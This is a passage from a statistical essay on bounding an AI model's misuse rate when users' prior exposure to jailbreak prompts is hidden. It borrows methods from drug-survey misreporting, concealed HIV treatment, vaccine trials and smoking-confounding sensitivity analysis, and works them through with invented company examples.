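The last column of the table is Levin's attributable fraction. Putting the formula for r0 into (p − r0)/p gives its usual form:

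π(ρ − 1) / (1 + π(ρ − 1))

As the previous section showed, this is the share of misuse that exposure accounts for only if r0 equals θ.

A lower limit on θ needs the causal ratio, r1/c, which is the factor by which exposure raised misuse among the people who were exposed. Suppose this ratio is at most C. Removing exposure would then leave at least 1/C of the exposed users' misuse and all of the unexposed users' misuse. The largest possible reduction occurs if exposed users account for every case, so

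θ ≥ p/C

This bound is Miettinen's formula from the previous section with the exposed share of cases set to its maximum of 100%. It does not depend on π, the exposed share of accounts, so if exposure at most quadruples misuse among exposed users, θ is at least a quarter of p whether 5% or 50% of users have seen jailbreaks.

In the previous section's invented example, p was 0.14% and the causal ratio was 4. A company that knew only these two numbers could conclude that θ was at least 0.035%, and the true value was 0.05%. To get a correct lower limit on r0, the company would have needed an R of at least 126, the crude ratio. Although θ describes a world that nobody can observe, a lower limit on θ may therefore be easier to defend than one on r0.

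But the causal ratio can be large. If a model refuses nearly every plain request and a known jailbreak still works, most exposed users who obtain prohibited help might have failed without the jailbreak. In the previous section's example of two users, the ratio was 23. If the company made plain requests even less likely to succeed but didn't fix the jailbreak, the ratio would rise, so a value of C that was high enough for an old model may be too low for its successor.

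### Kreider and Pepper's proportional means

Economists have used a related assumption to deal with false answers in surveys. Kreider and Pepper (2011), in *Identification of Expected Outcomes in a Data Error Mixing Model*, assume that the averages in two groups differ by some factor, which the researcher may know exactly or only within a range. They call this assumption multiplicative mean independence and show how it can help estimate illegal drug use when some people misreport it.

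Pepper's analysis of the school survey shows how wide the bounds are without such a factor. Pepper assumes only that false denials are at least as common as false claims, and that false answers make up no more than a certain share of all answers. If up to 30% of answers could be false, the reported rate of 42.4% implies that between 42.4% and 72.4% of the students used drugs. If the limit is 5%, the range is 42.4% to 47.4%.

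We can use the same 42.4% to see what assuming a factor adds. Suppose that exactly 5% of students answered falsely, and that drug use was twice as common among them as among the students who told the truth. The reported figure then implies rates of 88% for the untruthful students and 44% for the truthful ones, or 46.2% overall. If drug use was equally common in both groups, the overall rate would be 41.6%, which is lower than the reported rate because most students don't use drugs, so false claims would outnumber false denials. Either assumption narrows the range to a single number, but that number depends on the assumed factor.

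For misuse, the equivalent factor compares how often exposed users would have misused the model without exposure with how often unexposed users do. If we call it k, then c = k × r0 and

θ = r0(1 + π(k − 1))

The factor k measures confounding, and is 1 if there is none. In the previous section's example, k is about 31, π is 4.56% and r0 is 0.021%, which gives the correct θ of 0.05%.

The rate ratio ρ is the causal ratio multiplied by k. A company choosing R can therefore consider separately how much exposure helps people misuse the model and how much more inclined exposed users already were to misuse it. Laboratory tests of jailbreaks may give some idea of the causal ratio, but k depends on who looks for jailbreaks.

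### Whether the limit on the ratio is arbitrary

A company that wants to play down the role of exposure can set R to 2, its critics can set it to 1,000, and the data cannot rule out either. One might therefore object that choosing R is still guesswork. Horowitz and Manski considered a similar objection to λ, that a researcher who reports only the observed figure does not have to commit to any limit on the errors. They reply that without such a limit nobody can tell how far that figure is from the truth. In the published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), they again argue that it is more natural to estimate bounds than a single value that the data do not identify.

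Their argument also applies to R. A company that presents p as its model's intrinsic misuse rate implicitly assumes either that hardly any of its users are exposed or that exposed users behave like everyone else. Stating R makes this assumption explicit but does not justify the value chosen.

Outside evidence can help set a limit on false answers, though Pepper's experience with drug surveys is not very encouraging. In the studies of people under arrest, 20% to 30% gave inaccurate answers. For a national household survey, Biemer and Witt (1996) estimated that between 0% and 9% of drug users denied their use, but they had to assume that smokers and non-smokers misreport at the same rate. Pepper notes that the arrest studies might support a limit of 30%, and the household estimate a limit of 5%. He leaves the choice to the reader because nobody knows whether people under arrest hide drug use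 more or less than other people.

The company can avoid choosing R by reporting how large the ratio would have to be to change its conclusion. Pepper does this for trends in drug use. Reported use among twelfth-graders rose by 3.9 percentage points between 1992 and 1993. For use among all students to have fallen, use among those who did not take part in the survey would have had to drop by more than 22 points. Readers can decide whether such a drop is believable without agreeing on the most likely figure.

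For misuse, r0 falls to a fraction f of the observed rate when

ρ = 1 + (1/f − 1)/π

If 5% of users are exposed, r0 is less than a tenth of p only if exposed users misuse the model more than 181 times as often as the others. If 20% are exposed, this ratio must exceed 46. If even the company's critics think the ratio is at most 30, both sides can agree that r0 is at least a tenth of p in either case. They may still disagree about whether r0 is at least half of p, which requires a ratio of at most 21 with 5% exposed, or at most 6 with 20% exposed.

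### How sampling error widens the bounds

The limits so far assume that the company knows p and π exactly. If it estimates them from samples, the limits are uncertain too. Suppose the company assumes that ρ is between 1 and 21, and a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users finds that 5% have prior exposure. Ignoring sampling error, r0 is then between 0.05% and 0.1%.

If the 1,000 cases of misuse are a sample, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.094% to 0.106% for p and 3.6% to 6.4% for π. The lowest r0, from the lowest p and the highest π, is then about 0.041%, and the highest is 0.106%. Each interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, so this wider range contains the true r0 at least 90% of the time, provided the limits on ρ are right. A large enough survey and enough accounts would narrow the range, but only to 0.05% to 0.1%.

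A company that ignores sampling error can end up with bounds that are too narrow. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* describes this problem for a related class of bounds, whose estimates tend to be too narrow when samples are small. This can happen when a researcher calculates several upper limits and keeps the lowest. For example, a company might assume that r0 is the same in ten countries, estimate an upper limit for each, and use the lowest. The lowest estimate is likely to be low partly by chance, so it will tend to fall below the true limit. Kreider and Pepper proposed a correction for this bias in 2007.

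## Two medical cases of hidden exposure

Health researchers have faced hidden exposure in HIV surveys, where some patients conceal earlier treatment, and in vaccine trials, where nobody knows which participants came into contact with the virus. The HIV surveys are the closer parallel to AI misuse. They have an advantage over an AI company's records, because a laboratory can test a patient's blood or hair for HIV drugs and compare the result with what the patient said.

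### Drug-resistant HIV among people starting treatment

A person with HIV may carry drug-resistant virus because they caught a strain that was already resistant (transmitted resistance) or because the virus became resistant during earlier treatment that did not fully suppress it. To measure how common transmitted resistance is, a survey has to test people who have never taken HIV drugs.

In the notation used so far, p is the share of people starting treatment who carry resistant virus, and prior exposure is any earlier use of HIV drugs. The transmitted rate is r0, the share of those without prior exposure who carry resistant virus.

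*High levels of pretreatment and acquired HIV drug resistance in Nicaragua* (Girón‐Callejas, García‐Morales and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2016 national survey. The researchers analysed the virus of 171 adults who were starting or restarting treatment, and recorded whether each had taken HIV drugs before. The table gives the results for NNRTIs (non-nucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitors), a class of drugs that was part of Nicaragua's standard first treatment.

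| Reported prior exposure | People | With NNRTI-resistant virus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21 | 16 | 76.2% |
| No | 146 | 16 | 11.0% |
| Unknown | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 171 | 33 | 19.3% |

Because this survey recorded exposure, it can be used to test the bounds. Suppose it had shown only that 21 participants (12.3%) had prior exposure, but not which ones. If all 21 carried resistant virus, the other 12 cases would be among the remaining 150 people, and r0 would be 8.0%. If none of the 21 did, r0 would be 22.0%.

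Monotonicity is easy to accept here because HIV drugs favour resistant virus. Resistance must be at least as common among exposed people as among the unexposed, unless the exposed were far less likely to catch a resistant strain in the first place. So r0 is at most p, which narrows the range to 8.0% to 19.3%. The recorded 11.0% falls within it.

The lower limit is well above zero because the 21 exposed people cannot account for all 33 cases of resistance. At the invented AI company, exposure could account for every case of misuse, since there are 50,000 exposed users and only 1,000 cases.

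Even in Nicaragua, the lower limit is uncertain. The survey enrolled 171 people instead of the planned 239, and the 95% confidence interval for the exposed share runs from 5.8% to 24.3%. If the true share were 24.3%, exposed people could account for all the resistance and the lower limit would be zero.

Adding the rate ratio gives a single value. Resistance was 6.9 times as common among people who reported exposure (76.2% divided by 11.0%), and the formula for r0 gives

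19.3% / (1 + 0.123 × 5.9) = 11.2%

This is almost exactly the recorded rate. The small difference comes from the four people whose exposure was unknown. But the calculation is circular, because the ratio of 6.9 comes from the exposure records that are supposed to be unavailable in this test. Researchers without such records would have to get a ratio from another source.

They might have borrowed the ratio from a similar national survey in Vietnam from 2017 and 2018. *The prevalence of pre‐treatment and acquired HIV drug resistance in Vietnam* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 11.1% of people with prior exposure and 2.7% of people without it carried NNRTI-resistant virus, a ratio of 4.1. With that ratio, the estimate of r0 for Nicaragua would be 14.0%, about a quarter too high.

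Chance may explain much of the difference between the two ratios, since the Vietnamese figure for exposed people is based on 4 cases among 20 people. The surveys also admitted different people, because only the Vietnamese one required patients restarting treatment to have previously taken the drugs for less than a month. If an AI company borrowed a rate ratio from another model's users, those users could likewise differ from its own.

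### Patients who conceal earlier treatment

The recorded 11.0% depends on how accurately patients reported earlier treatment. Suppose that 10 of the 146 people who reported none had actually been treated, and that they carried resistant virus as often as the 21 who reported treatment. They would account for between 7 and 8 of the 16 cases, and the rate among people who were really untreated would be 6.2%.

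Drug tests in southern Africa suggest that concealment is often much more common than that. Mavhandu-Ramarumo, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Undisclosed exposure to antiretrovirals prior to treatment initiation*, tested blood and hair from 77 people who started HIV treatment at three South African clinics between 2017 and 2019. All 77 had said they had never received HIV drugs, but the tests found at least one of three common HIV drugs in 41 of them (53.2%).

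For *High prevalence of undisclosed antiretroviral drug use among individuals initiating HIV treatment* (2025), Moraka, Moyo and colleagues enrolled 192 people in and around Gaborone, Botswana, who were newly diagnosed with HIV and reported no earlier use of antiretroviral drugs. They had screened blood from 120 of them by the time of their analysis, and 36 (30.0%) had traces of the drugs.

These percentages do not show that concealment is rarer in Botswana, because a blood test of this kind may detect only drugs taken in the past few weeks, while hair keeps a longer record. In 16 of the 41 South African cases, the blood test was negative but the hair contained a drug. Blood tests alone would have identified 23 of the 77 people, or 30%, the same as in Botswana, although the two laboratories did not look for exactly the same drugs.

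A trace doesn't prove that the patient lied, either. Mavhandu-Ramarumo and colleagues point out that people also take some of these drugs for hepatitis B, to prevent HIV infection, or recreationally.

*Prior antiretroviral therapy exposure among clients presenting for HIV treatment initiation* (Benade, Maskew and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of detecting earlier HIV treatment in the same 89 people at three South African clinics in 2023. The methods were self-reports, clinic files, laboratory records and a blood test that can detect one drug for about 90 days. At least one method detected earlier treatment in 40 of the 89 people (45%). The table gives the share of those 40 that each method identified.

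| Method | Share of the 40 identified |
|---|---|
| Self-report | 40% |
| Clinic's electronic files | 43% |
| Blood test | 45% |
| Laboratory records of earlier HIV tests | 73% |
| Laboratory records and blood test together | 95% |

The paper says in one place that 16 people reported earlier treatment and in another that 21 did. The 40% is based on 16, and using 21 would make it 53%. All these shares are probably too high, because anyone whom every method missed is counted as untreated. Participants also knew the researchers would test their blood and search their records, so people who wanted to hide earlier treatment may have declined to take part.

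An earlier review by the same group, *Prior exposure to antiretroviral therapy among adult patients presenting for HIV treatment*, found that between 2% and 53% of people starting treatment across studies had been on it before. The two studies that relied entirely on self-report gave the lowest figures. The studies also differed in which patients they included, so self-report may not fully explain the lower figures.

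Benade and colleagues interviewed 11 people whose blood contained the drug although they had reported no earlier treatment. Seven admitted deliberately presenting themselves as new patients. Some had been sharing a partner's medicine. Others expected staff to shout at them for missing appointments or to demand a transfer letter from their previous clinic. One man said clinic staff had told him to start afresh. Three people still denied any earlier use.

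If an AI company asked its users whether they had read jailbreak prompts, they would have a similar reason to hide it, because they might expect the company to monitor or close their accounts. An anonymous survey might get more honest answers, but the company could not link them to accounts.

### When hidden exposure has an unexpected effect

Hidden exposure causes errors whose direction is not always easy to guess. In *The unintended outcome*, Sithole, Govender and colleagues (2025) looked for undiagnosed tuberculosis among South Africans with HIV who reported taking no HIV drugs in the previous 90 days. Earlier research had led them to expect tuberculosis in 5% to 10% of such people, but they found only one case among the first 100. They suspected that some participants were secretly taking HIV drugs, which protect against tuberculosis.

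Urine tests confirmed that many people were already on HIV treatment. Of 404 participants, 79 (20%) had taken the HIV drug tenofovir within about the past week, including 57 of the 353 who said they had never had treatment. But tuberculosis was more common among the people with hidden treatment (6 of 79, or 8%) than among the others (8 of 325, or 2%), so removing the people with hidden treatment would have made the tuberculosis rate even lower.

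There were only 14 cases of tuberculosis, so this is weak evidence about the size of the difference. The researchers suggest that men who move for work may explain it, since most of the people with tuberculosis were men and people who move can have trouble transferring between clinics. If so, this is the same kind of confounding that intent may cause in AI misuse, except that here it hides a benefit of exposure instead of exaggerating a harm.

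Concealed exposure may also have a different effect from reported exposure. Mavhandu-Ramarumo and colleagues had resistance data for 13 of the people with drug traces and 18 of those without. Counting even rare variants of the virus, they found at least one resistance mutation in 8 of the 13 and 11 of the 18, about 61% of each group. The samples are tiny, and some people without traces may have taken drugs long before, so the true ratio could be well above 1. But these data don't support applying Nicaragua's ratio of 6.9 to people who conceal their treatment.

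Nicaragua's figures support the same conclusion. If self-report there had identified only 40% of people with prior exposure, as in the study by Benade and colleagues, about 31 of the 146 supposedly untreated people would have had earlier treatment. At a resistance rate of 76.2%, they would have contributed 24 cases of resistance, but the whole group had only 16. Either fewer people concealed treatment in Nicaragua, or those who did carried resistant virus less often than those who reported treatment.

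### From transmitted to pretreatment resistance

The World Health Organization (WHO) at first recommended measuring transmitted drug resistance in people who had probably caught HIV recently. Recent infection mattered because, without treatment, fitter virus gradually replaces many resistant strains, so a later test may miss them.

As Rhee, Kassaye and colleagues (2020) explain in *HIV‐1 transmitted drug resistance surveillance*, these surveys were not nationally representative. Where new infections were rare, it was also hard to find enough participants in a reasonable time. In 2015, the WHO made pretreatment resistance its main target instead, in effect switching from r0 to p. Pretreatment resistance is any resistance found in people who are starting or restarting standard first treatment, whether they caught a resistant strain or their virus became resistant during earlier treatment.

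Concealment is another reason to prefer p. An expert panel (Günthard, Calvez and colleagues, 2018) concluded in *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Drug Resistance* that transmitted resistance cannot be reliably determined in some settings because patients often do not disclose earlier treatment. The panel added that researchers increasingly recognise undisclosed treatment as the source of much of the resistance found in supposedly untreated people in poorer countries.

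Pretreatment resistance is also the more useful figure for choosing drugs. Many clinics cannot test each patient's virus, so health authorities must choose one standard treatment for everyone who arrives. A drug may fail against a resistant virus regardless of how the resistance arose. The WHO calls for urgent action when NNRTI resistance among people starting treatment passes 10%. In Nicaragua, the 95% confidence interval for p was 12.2% to 29.1%, entirely above that threshold. The interval for people who reported no prior exposure was 6.0% to 19.3%, which includes 10%. Girón‐Callejas and colleagues could therefore recommend that Nicaragua consider other drugs, even though they had not established whether transmitted resistance alone exceeded 10%.

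But if p rises, more people may be catching resistant strains, or more may be restarting treatment after dropping out, and p alone does not show which. Helping patients stay on treatment would directly reduce the number who drop out and restart, but it would do less about resistant strains that untreated people pass on to each other.

For this reason, some researchers still want to measure transmitted resistance. *Piloting a surveillance system for HIV drug resistance in the European Union* describes it as the main focus of surveillance at the European level. Rhee and colleagues also call for renewed effort. In studies of people described as untreated, they found that the median resistance rate in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 3.6% in studies published between 2009 and 2013 to 6.0% in those published between 2014 and 2019. But if concealment became more common as treatment programmes grew,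 some of this increase could be resistance from earlier treatment.

An AI company could make a similar change by reporting the misuse rate among accounts in their first month. It can estimate this rate without asking what users have read elsewhere. The company should label it as a rate for new accounts rather than new users, since the account owners may have used other companies' models.

### Vaccine trials that do not measure contact with the virus

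In vaccine research, "exposure" usually means contact with the virus, and the vaccine is the treatment under study. A trial can record who received the vaccine and who fell ill, but it usually cannot record who was exposed. Stensrud and Smith (2021), in *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown*, show what researchers can still learn from such a trial about the vaccine's effect on exposed people.

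Besides random assignment to vaccine or control, their result needs two assumptions:

- **No effect on exposure.** Receiving the vaccine does not change whether a person meets the virus. This is plausible in a blinded trial, where participants do not know which injection they got and so cannot become less careful because of it.
- **Exposure necessity.** Nobody gets the disease without meeting the virus.

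Let e be the share of participants who meet the virus. Among those who do, let v be the risk of disease with the vaccine and u the risk without it. Random assignment and the first assumption make e the same in both groups, apart from chance. By the second assumption, people who do not meet the virus contribute no cases. The disease rate is therefore ev in the vaccinated group and eu in the control group. Dividing one by the other gives

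ev / eu = v / u

The unknown e cancels out, so the trial's ordinary risk ratio is also the risk ratio among people exposed to the virus, even though nobody knows who they were.

The absolute effect, u − v, is harder to find. The difference between the two groups' disease rates is e(u − v), so the researcher has to divide it by e, which the trial does not measure. But e is at most 1, and it is at least the disease rate in the control group, because everyone who fell ill must have been exposed to the virus. These limits on e also bound the absolute effect.

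Stensrud and Smith applied this to a trial of ChAdOx1, the Oxford COVID-19 vaccine, using an interim analysis of 11,636 participants. Within 80 days of the second dose, 0.9% of vaccinated people and 3.1% of the control group had developed the disease, a risk ratio of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.44). The absolute reduction in risk among people exposed to the virus was between 0.022 and 0.70, before allowing for sampling error. The table shows how this reduction depends on e.

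| Share who met the virus, e | Risk after contact without the vaccine, u | Absolute reduction, u − v |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 90% | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 60% | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| 3.6% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3.1% | 1 | 0.70 |

Stensrud and Smith assumed the 60% figure, partly because many participants were health-care workers. They had in mind the amount of virus that someone might encounter while caring for a COVID-19 patient in protective equipment. The 3.6% row is based on a choir practice in Washington state in March 2020, after which 52 of the 61 people present developed the disease. If "exposure" means contact with as much virus as the singers encountered, the risk after exposure is about 0.85, and very few trial participants can have been exposed.

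All these rows describe the same trial and have the same risk ratio. The absolute effect changes because the definition of exposure changes. The rate ratio for misuse likewise changed between the narrow and broad definitions of exposure to jailbreak prompts.

### Two meanings of "biological effect"

Researchers sometimes want to know a vaccine's "biological" effect, meaning its effect once a person has been exposed to the virus, rather than one that depends on how widely the virus is circulating. Stensrud and Smith show that "biological effect" can refer to two different quantities.

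"The vaccine's effect" could mean its effect among people who happened to be exposed to the virus during the trial, or its effect if researchers deliberately exposed everyone, as they do in a challenge trial. The two can differ if the vaccine works better for some people than for others, because the people exposed by chance may be unusual. For example, they may work in hospitals and be younger or healthier than the rest.

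The risk ratio of 0.30 applies to the people who happened to be exposed to the virus. Stensrud and Smith did not try to estimate the effect of exposing everyone because they lacked the necessary data on characteristics such as age, occupation and other illnesses.

The rate among the unexposed, r0, and the counterfactual rate, θ, differ in a similar way. In both fields, the distinction matters most when people in the naturally occurring group are unlike everyone else.

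### Where the comparison with misuse fails

Users can misuse the model without prior exposure, because plain requests sometimes succeed, so e no longer cancels out of the ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of users have prior exposure, and that the misuse rate is 0.30% among them and 0.05% among the rest. The total rate is 0.10%. The company then gives a random half of its accounts a safeguard that cuts the misuse rate among exposed users to 0.06% but does not affect plain requests. The total rate in that half is 0.052%. The ratio of the total rates is 0.52, although the safeguard's true ratio among exposed users is 0.2.

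Assuming anyway that nobody can misuse a model without having seen a jailbreak prompt would not help to find the intrinsic rate, because r0 and θ would then both be zero by definition.

Users also choose their exposure, since people who intend misuse may look for jailbreak prompts. Trial participants choose some of their contacts too, but this does not bias the risk ratio, because random assignment makes the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups alike in how careful they are. A company that wants to know θ is asking about the effect of exposure itself, which nobody has assigned at random.

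The assumption that treatment does not affect exposure can hold when a company assigns a safeguard at random. Prior exposure happens before the month in which the company counts misuse, so a safeguard introduced at the start of that month cannot change it. The safeguard could change exposure in later months, because users who get more refusals may look for jailbreaks. If users choose between two models themselves, the groups may differ in exposure from the start.

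The HIV surveys do not depend on the assumption that exposure is necessary, but they can use the traces that drugs leave in the body. An AI company would need another way to check users' histories, even for a small sample.

Confounding is probably also weaker in the HIV surveys than in AI misuse. The equivalent of θ is the share of all patients who would carry resistant virus if none had taken HIV drugs before. In Nicaragua, if we knew only the exposed share and assumed monotonicity, we could place θ between 7.0% and 19.3%. The rate among untreated people may be a fair estimate of θ, because patients do not seek early treatment because they caught a resistant strain. The estimate could still be somewhat inaccurate if patients with earlier treatment caught HIV when resistant strains were rarer.

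The necessity assumption nearly holds for one narrow kind of misuse, in which a user obtains prohibited help by pasting in a long jailbreak text that already circulates elsewhere. Nearly all of these users must have come across the text. A company could assign a new safeguard to a random half of its accounts and compare how often this misuse occurs in each half over a month. The ratio would estimate the safeguard's effect among users who had seen such texts before the month began, provided that few others found them during it. The company would not need to know how many such users there were, but it would learn nothing about misuse through plain requests, the part that would remain without exposure.

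## Comparing two models whose users differ in exposure

When people choose which of two models to use, one may have a higher misuse rate only because it attracts more users who have seen jailbreak prompts. Epidemiologists faced a similar problem with smoking in the 1950s. Smokers developed lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, but the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a hidden genetic factor might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

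In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered objections of this kind in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* in 2009) by working out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole difference.

### Cornfield's condition

Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) restate the argument in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking were harmless and a gene caused the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If it were only three times as common, smokers would have at most three times the risk. The ratio would be that high only if nobody without the gene ever got cancer, because any cases among those people would bring it closer to 1.

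If 10% of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it. If 12% of non-smokers did, the gene could not explain the difference even if every smoker had it, because 100% is only 8.3 times 12%. Nobody had found a factor so closely tied to smoking, so Cornfield and colleagues concluded that confounding alone could not account for the association.

The gene would also have to raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold, because even if every smoker and no non-smoker carried it, the difference between the groups could be no larger than the gene's own effect. Both conditions are usually named after Cornfield, but Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, notes that Cornfield proved only the one about how common the factor is. Schlesselman added the other in 1978.

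To apply this to AI misuse, we replace smoking with the choice of model, the gene with prior exposure, and cancer with misuse. In an invented example, models A and B have 1,000,000 accounts each, and 1,000 accounts misuse A while 1,800 misuse B, so B's misuse rate is 1.8 times A's. If prior exposure explains the whole gap, it must be at least 1.8 times as common among B's users as among A's, and exposed users must misuse a model at least 1.8 times as often as unexposed users.

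The company has to compare the share of each model's users who had prior exposure. Comparing how likely exposed and unexposed people are to choose B won't work because, as Leppälä points out, the ratio of those probabilities can be arbitrarily close to 1 however large the gap in outcomes. Suppose B had 990,000 users and A had 10,000, and that 20% of B's users and 2% of A's had prior exposure. Exposure would be ten times as common among B's users, yet 99.9% of exposed people and 98.8% of unexposed people would use B, a ratio of about 1.01.

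### The bounding factor

Each of Cornfield's conditions puts a limit on one strength while allowing the other to be as large as it likes. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a tighter limit that uses both:

- **a** is the exposed share among B's users divided by the exposed share among A's users.
- **b** is the misuse rate among exposed users divided by the rate among unexposed users of the same model. If it differs between the models, b is the larger value.

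b is the rate ratio ρ from the earlier sections. It therefore includes any greater inclination of exposed users to misuse a model, as well as what exposure did to them.

Hidden exposure can multiply the ratio of the two misuse rates by at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

To see where this comes from, suppose the two models are equally easy to misuse. Unexposed users misuse either one at rate r0, and exposed users at rate b × r0. If π is the exposed share among A's users, the share among B's is aπ. A's misuse rate is then r0(1 + π(b − 1)) and B's is r0(1 + aπ(b − 1)), so the ratio of B's rate to A's is

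(1 + aπ(b − 1)) / (1 + π(b − 1))

If a and b are above 1, this ratio increases with π. Since aπ is a share of B's users, it can't exceed 1, so π can't exceed 1/a. The ratio is therefore at most ab/(a + b − 1), its value at π = 1/a.

This derivation assumes that users are either exposed or not, and that b is the same for both models. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the limit holds without these assumptions, and with several hidden factors.

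Dividing the observed ratio by the bounding factor gives the lowest true ratio compatible with a and b. The true ratio compares standardised rates, which are the misuse rates the two models would have if both had the same mix of exposed and unexposed users. If exposure is at most 1.5 times as common among B's users and b is at most 10, the bounding factor is 15/10.5 = 1.43, and B's standardised rate is at least 1.8/1.43 = 1.26 times A's. If the company treats its cases as a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio is 1.67 to 1.94. Dividing the lower end by 1.43 gives 1.17, which is still above 1, so exposure of this strength cannot explain the whole gap.

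The bounding factor is always smaller than both a and b when they are above 1, so it makes the case against Fisher's gene stronger than Cornfield's conditions do. In one large study from the 1950s, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 would meet both of Cornfield's conditions. Ding and VanderWeele calculate that such a gene could explain a risk ratio of at most 5.63, so smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 1.91.

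### The E-value

A researcher who does not want to specify both a and b can ask how large they would have to be if they were equal. Call this common value x and the observed ratio R. Exposure can explain the whole gap only if x²/(2x − 1) is at least R. Setting the two equal gives x² − 2Rx + R = 0, and the larger solution is

x = R + √(R(R − 1))

In 2017, VanderWeele and Ding named this number the E-value. For smoking and lung cancer, it is 20.95. For the two AI models, it is 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 3.0, so exposure could not explain the whole gap if a and b were both below 3.

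The value of a can be below 3 if b is above 3, so exposure does not have to be three times as common among B's users. The table shows combinations of a and b that would explain the whole gap between the two invented models.

| Rate ratio between exposed and unexposed users, b | Lowest possible a | a needed if 5% of A's users are exposed | Exposed share of B's users in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
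| 2 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 89% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 49% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 29% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 18% |
| 21 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 10% |

If exposed users misuse a model ten times as often as unexposed users, exposure need only be about twice as common among B's users as among A's to explain the observed difference in misuse. A company that reported the E-value of 3.0 and argued that a threefold difference in exposure was unlikely would have missed that a twofold difference could be enough.

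However, the lowest possible a is enough only in an extreme case. With b at 10, all of B's users and 51% of A's would have to be exposed. If only 5% of A's users are exposed, exposure must be 3.6 times as common among B's. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) acknowledge that the E-value is very conservative when the hidden factor is rare in both groups, and suggest avoiding it if researchers know in advance that the factor is rare. A company with a rough idea of the exposed shares should use the full formula for the ratio instead.

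Prior exposure may not be the only hidden difference between the models' users. If B also attracts more people who intend misuse, the company can apply the same bounding factor to types of user, such as "intends misuse and has been exposed". Then a is the ratio for the type most overrepresented among B's users, and b is the highest misuse rate of any type divided by the lowest. In the earlier example of intent, people who didn't intend misuse never misused the model, so b is infinite and the bounding factor equals a.

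### How large the two strengths might be

There is little evidence about b for real AI models. Tensor Trust players tended to reuse attacks that had beaten them, which is only indirect evidence but is a reason not to assume that b is small.

A company that can't defend any limit on b can still use a limit on a alone, because the bounding factor never exceeds a. If exposure is at most 1.3 times as common among B's users, B's standardised rate is at least 1.8/1.3 = 1.38 times A's, however strongly exposure is associated with misuse. An anonymous survey of both models' users might be enough to estimate a, even if many people conceal their exposure. If 40% of exposed users in each group admit it and nobody falsely claims it, the ratio of the two reported shares is still correct.

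The value of a probably depends on which models the company compares. Zeng and colleagues found a 35-fold spread in harassment in users' first messages, which suggests that different chatbots' users could also differ greatly in exposure. Successive versions of the same model probably have more similar users, unless a new jailbreak has spread between the two periods.

### Rosenbaum's Γ and the marginal sensitivity model's Λ

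Other methods limit only how strongly hidden factors are related to people's choice of model. Those factors can affect misuse to any extent, so the company doesn't need to choose b. These methods use the odds of choosing B, the probability of choosing B divided by the probability of choosing A.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method suits matched data. The company pairs each of B's accounts with one of A's that matches it on recorded characteristics, such as country and account age. Γ (gamma) limits how much the odds of choosing B can differ between two users who match on these characteristics. If Γ is 1, users' hidden characteristics are unrelated to their choice, while a Γ of 2 allows one user's odds to be up to twice the other's.

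Suppose the company forms 100,000 pairs. In 280 of them, exactly one of the two accounts misuses its model. It is B's account in 180 pairs and A's in 100. If the models are equally easy to misuse and Γ is 1, the misusing account is equally likely to be on either model. If Γ is larger, people inclined to misuse could favour B, and the expected share of these pairs in which B's account is the misusing one could be as high as

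Γ / (1 + Γ)

If the two models were equally safe, a Γ of 1.8 could produce the observed share of 180/280, or 64%. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, a Γ of about 1.4 would be enough to make the result compatible with equal safety.

The marginal sensitivity model suits comparisons in which the company weights accounts instead of pairing them. Each account's weight is 1 divided by the probability that a user with the same recorded characteristics would choose that account's model. If 80% of long-standing users choose B, each of their accounts on B counts 1.25 times and each on A counts 5 times. The weighted accounts on each model then represent all long-standing users.

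These weights are wrong if the choice also depends on something the company has not recorded. Λ (lambda) is the largest factor by which a user's true odds of choosing B can differ from the odds that the records imply. Suppose the company has recorded nothing useful about its 2,000,000 users, half of whom chose each model. Every account then has a weight of 2. If Λ is 1.8, people inclined to misuse could have odds of 1.8 to 1 of choosing B, a probability of 64.3%. In that case, a misusing account on B should count 1/0.643 = 1.56 times, and one on A should count 1/0.357 = 2.8 times. The 1,800 cases on B and the 1,000 on A would then each have a weighted total of about 2,800, leaving no gap between the models.

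In this example, Γ and Λ both have to reach 1.8, which is also Cornfield's minimum for a. They agree because people inclined to misuse are so rare that the average user is nearly the same as a user without that inclination. When a hidden factor is common, Γ and Λ can differ greatly, because Γ compares two users and Λ compares one user with the average. If half the users in a group have odds of 2 and the other half have odds of 1/2, the group's overall odds are 1, so Λ is 2 and Γ is 4.

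*Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same division between matched and weighted data. It uses Γ for the confounding strength in both sensitivity models, so a company that borrows a value of Γ from another analysis should check which model it came from.

### The dispute over E-values

*Sensitivity analysis*, a guide from the Harvard social science institute IQSS, describes the E-value as perhaps the most common measure of sensitivity to hidden confounding, but also one of the most controversial and misinterpreted. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) object in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that the E-value adds no information, because researchers calculate it from the estimate they already have.

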